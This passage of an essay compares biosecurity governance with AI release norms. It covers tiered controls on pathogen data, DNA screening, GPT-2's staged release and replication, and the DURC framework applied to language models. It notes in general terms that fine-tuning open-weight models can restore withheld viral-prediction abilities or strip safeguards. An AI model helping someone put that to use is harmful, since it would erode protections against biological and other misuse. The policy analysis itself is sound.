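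Withholding training data seems to limit what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and the model then did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect people. Developers who removed viral proteins from the training data of ESM3, a protein model, saw a similar loss. But in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) also describe an experiment in which some of them trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people. The model got better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and which variants of the covid virus escape immunity. These tests measured prediction, which is a long way from designing a working pandemic virus, but they suggest that if a model's parameters are public, anyone with the right data can undo some of the effect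 of leaving that data out.

### Proposals for controlling access

In 2025 the National Academies held a workshop on how to disseminate computational biology. The Academies' workshops collect participants' views and make no joint recommendations, so this one proposed no restrictions of its own.

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, published that May, Jassi Pannu and colleagues proposed more specifically that evaluators test biological models before release and give priority to the few capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, such as predicting or generating more transmissible variants of a dangerous virus. These capabilities closely resemble the experiments that biologists had worried about for decades. Developers whose models might have them would bear the burden, and could then add safeguards or limit access. *AIxBio*, a page from the Johns Hopkins Center for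 Health Security, where Pannu works, lists two harms that governance should cover at a minimum: bringing back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, and creating new pathogens that could start a pandemic. However, an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, may pass a test before release and learn the capability afterwards, as the Evo 2 experiment suggests.

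That is an argument for controlling the data as well. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, proposed this in *Science* in February 2026. A companion paper by Bloomfield and Berke's group sorts data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels" according to what a model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below; most biological data are here |
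| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or evade detection |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, escape immunity or resist treatment |
| 4 | Which changes make potential human pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains |

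Fouchier's results would presumably fall in the top level. Data at level 0 would stay open to everyone, and controls would tighten with each level above it. These might include identity checks, activity logs and download limits. For especially sensitive data, researchers would use a trusted research environment, a secure system to which approved users send their code. The data stay in that system, as do the parameters of models trained on the most hazardous material. This resembles the secure channel that NSABB asked for in 2012. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge.

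The proposal covers newly created data, because data that are already public cannot be withdrawn. Its proponents expect it to help open science, because releasing a model is less worrying if the data needed to retrain it for harm are hard to get. More than 100 researchers gave their support after a meeting for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that they had endorsed the framework, but the companion paper mentions only an endorsement of data controls in general, which is much easier to agree on.

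The five levels rest on the assumption that a model needs data about what viral mutations do before it can predict their effects well. This may be wrong, because several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models can generalise widely from such data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) somewhat supports the broader approach, because it expects biological AI to keep depending on large datasets, but this does not settle which datasets matter.

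Outbreaks also complicate the proposal, because scientists most need to share data on a virus while it is spreading, which is when those data may be most dangerous. The proposal would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Someone would have to decide quickly whether an outbreak qualifies, and the virus's data would be hard to restrict again.

A January 2026 framework by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello, for the security non-profit NTI, would apply managed access to AI tools rather than to data, so that only users who had passed a check could use the riskier tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats this as a complement to the data levels. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, also recommends managed access, but starts by arguing that American biological data are too scattered and incompatible for scientists to use well. If that is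 right, a common access system could appeal to researchers who care little about biosecurity. Koblentz hoped that linked interests of this kind would draw people into collaboration.

A further check is possible when someone tries to turn a design into DNA. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined other executives and scientists in asking Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. NIH has since told the researchers it funds to buy only from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy, starting in July 2027. That leaves out buyers without federal funding, and only Congress can extend the requirement to them, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

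## The AI debate over publication and release

In 2019, about eight years after the dispute over two H5N1 papers and the risk of a pandemic, AI researchers argued over a model that they feared could be used to produce fake news. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a group of researchers had already asked which norms from other dual-use fields would suit AI. They suggested starting with cryptography, because both fields involve algorithms that run on ordinary computers and can protect people as well as harm them.

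### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI held back the trained parameters, or weights, of the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. Over the following months it released larger and larger versions and looked for misuse after each one. OpenAI called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", as Shevlane and Dafoe recounted in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). "Responsible disclosure" is a computer security term for telling a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public.

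The fear had some basis. Kreps and McCain (2019), in *Not Your Father's Bots*, gave each of 500 people one article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. Between 58% and 72% of readers found each of the three GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for the original *New York Times* article. The experiment used one of the smaller versions of GPT-2. But a disinformation campaign takes more than credible articles, since somebody still has to get people to read them.

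In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, rebuilt the largest version of GPT-2 and put it online while OpenAI was still withholding its own. They wanted to show that partial publication was futile because a malicious actor could easily do the same. OpenAI released its largest version that November. The students showed that a small team could copy the model, but not that withholding it was pointless. Most people who want to post fake reviews cannot train a language model, and the students' release gave them access to one.

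Other developers gave security reasons for releasing similar models. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that researchers could study the threat and build detectors. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he acknowledged the dangers but argued that they were a reason for openness, since defenders need the same tools as attackers.

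### More than two options

Much of this argument treated release as a yes-or-no question, which tends to polarise people. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, broke the decision into three choices.

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Content: what to release | A finished tool, the source code, the training data, the trained model, or only a paper with more or less detail |
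| Timing: when to release it | At once, on a fixed date, after regular reviews of the risk, after an outside event such as a rival's release, or in stages |
| Distribution: who gets it | Everyone, people who ask and pass a check, people with a recognised safety clearance, or a trusted group of laboratories |

OpenAI mainly varied the content and timing of GPT-2's release. Grover's developers varied distribution. They first sent the larger weights only to researchers who emailed them, then released those weights to everyone several months later. Checking such requests was hard. Ovadya and Whittlestone, who wanted someone to fund a proper system, noted that researchers often relied on "error-prone ad-hoc Googling".

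They also gave a reason for delay that still holds after the students' replication. Misuse becomes much harder to stop once a technique is easy to use and has proved useful to the people misusing it, a one-way process they called an "access ratchet". The developers of Face2Face, a program that changes a person's expressions in a video, had kept their code private, and three years later nobody had turned the technique into an easy-to-use product. A delay of that length gives defenders time to prepare, even if the technique eventually spreads.

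Several of their ideas came from biology, including safety levels and case-by-case review by outside experts. But they had not examined whether these practices work well in the fields that use them. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with other groups, similarly cautions in *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* that even in those fields the problem is "not entirely solved".

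### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had borrowed too much from computer security. They asked when publishing a result helps people who would misuse it more than people trying to prevent misuse. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication makes the most difference to those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Releasing a model's weights matters most to people who cannot afford to train one, and releasing code matters most to people who could not write it from the paper.

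The same questions apply to defenders, but it also matters how many people will work on a defence, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to distribute. With software flaws, these factors favour defenders. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically, and attackers may well find the flaw without help. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have cloned a chief executive's voice to deceive someone over the telephone, and no update will stop people from recognising each other by voice. Detectors help only partly. When Grover's developers filtered out the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

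Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases". They argued from general features of the field and did not measure the fraction.

Developers often argue that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set that argument aside and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good rule for a field that can coordinate, but a single laboratory that follows it may achieve little more than a delay if its rivals will publish regardless.

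### The case for openness

Two arguments for openness are stronger than the claim that secrecy is futile. The first is that outsiders find faults. Cryptographers publish their systems so that as many people as possible can look for weaknesses, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) warns that many flaws in AI systems may go undetected without similar transparency. The second is that researchers need code and data to check each other's results. The institute notes that researchers often cannot reproduce published machine learning findings, which is dangerous when a model diagnoses patients.

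Openness also spreads the benefits. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024. That was almost double the number a year earlier, and the number of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America rose sharply. The centre accepts that evidence of the wider economic benefit is still limited, but a researcher with little money can study and adapt a free model in ways that a company selling access to its model may not allow.

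The argument about power is probably the hardest to answer. If only a few companies may hold the best models, they decide who uses the technology and on what terms, and outsiders learn less about what they are building. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that publication usually helps security, but they agreed that openness makes it easier to hold laboratories accountable. The Montreal institute adds that a company could use "alternative release strategies" as a pretext for suppressing findings that threaten its interests. It still recommends stricter norms, but with a public list of rejected papers and the reasons for rejecting them.

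Giving vetted researchers access would satisfy much of the scientific case for openness, but it would not answer the argument about power, because whoever did the vetting would control who gets access. Even if Shevlane and Dafoe are right about security, they did not count the general benefits of publication, which could outweigh the harm.

### Borrowing biology's categories

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, made the most direct attempt to bring biology's rules into AI. They took the seven kinds of experiment that NSABB had listed in 2007 as signs of DURC and looked for an equivalent of each in language models. They matched making a pathogen more harmful with persuasive disinformation, faked videos and stronger cyberattacks. They matched defeating a vaccine with the way language models had outpaced fact-checking and tools that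 detect machine-written text, and spreading a pathogen more easily with disguising malicious code or intent.

Some of the matches are loose. Grinbaum and Adomaitis match a virus's wider host range, which lets it infect more kinds of victim, with falling costs, which increase the number of possible attackers. A larger difficulty is their conclusion that research on language models in general can count as DURC. NSABB meant the category to cover only a small part of biology, and a reviewer can't use a category that covers a whole field of AI to decide which papers to worry about.

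Grinbaum and Adomaitis themselves raised several doubts about applying biology's dual-use framework to language models. Strict rules could obstruct the online publication of models and burden less established teams. Biologists had struggled with guidance that asked them to consider scenarios "highly unlikely but still credible". Reviewers also cannot easily weigh risks against benefits for a model with no particular intended purpose. Grinbaum and Adomaitis still defended the idea, partly for its symbolic value as a public acknowledgement that language models affect the whole of society. Their practical recommendations, such as testing models for abuse before release and publishing the results, do not depend on the framework's seven categories.

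Others have proposed simpler procedures. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, in *Thorny Roses*, call dual use "an ill-defined problem" in language research and offer a checklist. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, recommends early risk assessment and review by ethics committees like those in medicine. The Montreal institute suggested a category like DURC and a way to score papers. Each reviewer would rate the likelihood of listed risks from 0 to 5, multiply each rating by a weight for severity, and add up the results. If the reviewers' average total exceeded a threshold, the journal could reject the paper, send it to experts or impose conditions. This method is quick, but it treats the problem as tame. Somebody has to choose the weights and the threshold, and NSABB's members could not agree on those judgements.

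### Who cites Koblentz

Biology's wider debate has clearly influenced these proposals, but there is little sign that Koblentz has. Ovadya and Whittlestone, Shevlane and Dafoe, the Montreal institute, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis do not cite his article, even though Grinbaum and Adomaitis retell the H5N1 dispute. Other work in AI governance may cite him, but these are works where one would expect a citation. The ideas they share with him come from NSABB, the WHO and general biosafety practice.

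Koblentz's absence is most surprising in Gruetzemacher's *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems* (2018). Gruetzemacher took "wicked" from Rittel and Webber, and "super wicked" from Levin and colleagues' work on climate change. A super wicked problem has four further features: time is running out, no central authority is in charge, the people trying to solve the problem also cause it, and everyone gives too much weight to short-term benefits. Gruetzemacher applied these to military AI, automation and, above all, artificial general intelligence. The label covers AI policy as a whole, so we can learn little from it about any particular release.

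Gruetzemacher nevertheless gave advice similar to Koblentz's, recommending organised communication and an online platform where everyone affected could map the arguments, perhaps maintained by Partnership on AI. This came close to naming a collaborative capacity builder, which Koblentz did not do. Partnership on AI has done some of this work, and in May 2020 it held two workshops on publication norms with the Montreal institute. The similar advice only weakly supports Koblentz, though, since both authors drew on the same tradition of research on wicked problems.

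### GPT-2 in Koblentz's table

In February 2019, GPT-2 looked like a case of the hegemonic strategy, because one company held the weights and imposed its decision on researchers who objected. But OpenAI controlled only its own copy. Once the students had built another, the competitive strategy fitted better, because several teams could make such a model and each decided for itself what to release. The episode never fitted the authoritative strategy, because other developers had not agreed to abide by OpenAI's judgement. The table helps show that a developer can use staged release to hold a technology back only while others are unable or unwilling to build it.

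Rival developers could hold a technology back for longer if they agreed to act together. Among the companies alone, this would be a collaborative strategy. If their customers also count as parties, a few firms would hold the power, and the strategy would be hegemonic if the customers contested it. A government could act as a capacity builder by convening the talks. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) concluded that responsible innovation in AI is a collective action problem that needs governments to coordinate internationally.

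### How companies release models now

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now usually keep their best models on computers they control and let customers send requests to the models. The companies can then refuse a request, watch for misuse or close an account. When a company also checks users first, the arrangement is called managed access. OpenAI initially offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, this way to selected testers.

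Other developers publish their models' weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones, so a company that withholds its weights probably delays wide access to a given ability by months rather than years. That delay may still matter if defenders use it to prepare. A developer that publishes weights also gives up control over safeguards, since anyone who downloads the model can try to remove them.

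### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

Funding gives governments much less control over AI than over biology. The US government funded both H5N1 teams, and its 2026 policy on dangerous research relies on the threat of cutting off such funding. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that private companies pay for most of the important work on language models, so this threat has little effect there. The threat is also weak against privately funded biology research, but in AI most of the leading developers are privately funded. Governments would need other means, such as licensing or control over computer chips.

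Copying is also far easier with AI models. Training a leading model takes money and expertise, as repeating Fouchier's work would, but a person with a copy of the weights can skip the training. One objection to withholding a virology paper is that published methods are hard to use. That objection is much weaker for model weights than for a paper on how to train a model.

A general-purpose model also has many more legitimate users than a modified flu virus. The same program can summarise a contract, help with homework and write a fraudulent email. Cutting the methods from Fouchier's paper would mainly have inconvenienced influenza researchers and health officials, whereas withholding a language model affects nearly everyone who might use one. Broad restrictions therefore block more legitimate use in AI, which is a reason to restrict particular abilities or users instead.

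Developers cannot recall model weights once people have downloaded them, just as a journal cannot recall a published method. But the method stays as it was, while users can retrain an open-weight model to do things its developer tried to prevent. The owner of a hosted model, however, can change or withdraw it after release. Companies that check users before giving them access to a hosted model already run something like the secure channel that NSABB wanted in 2012.
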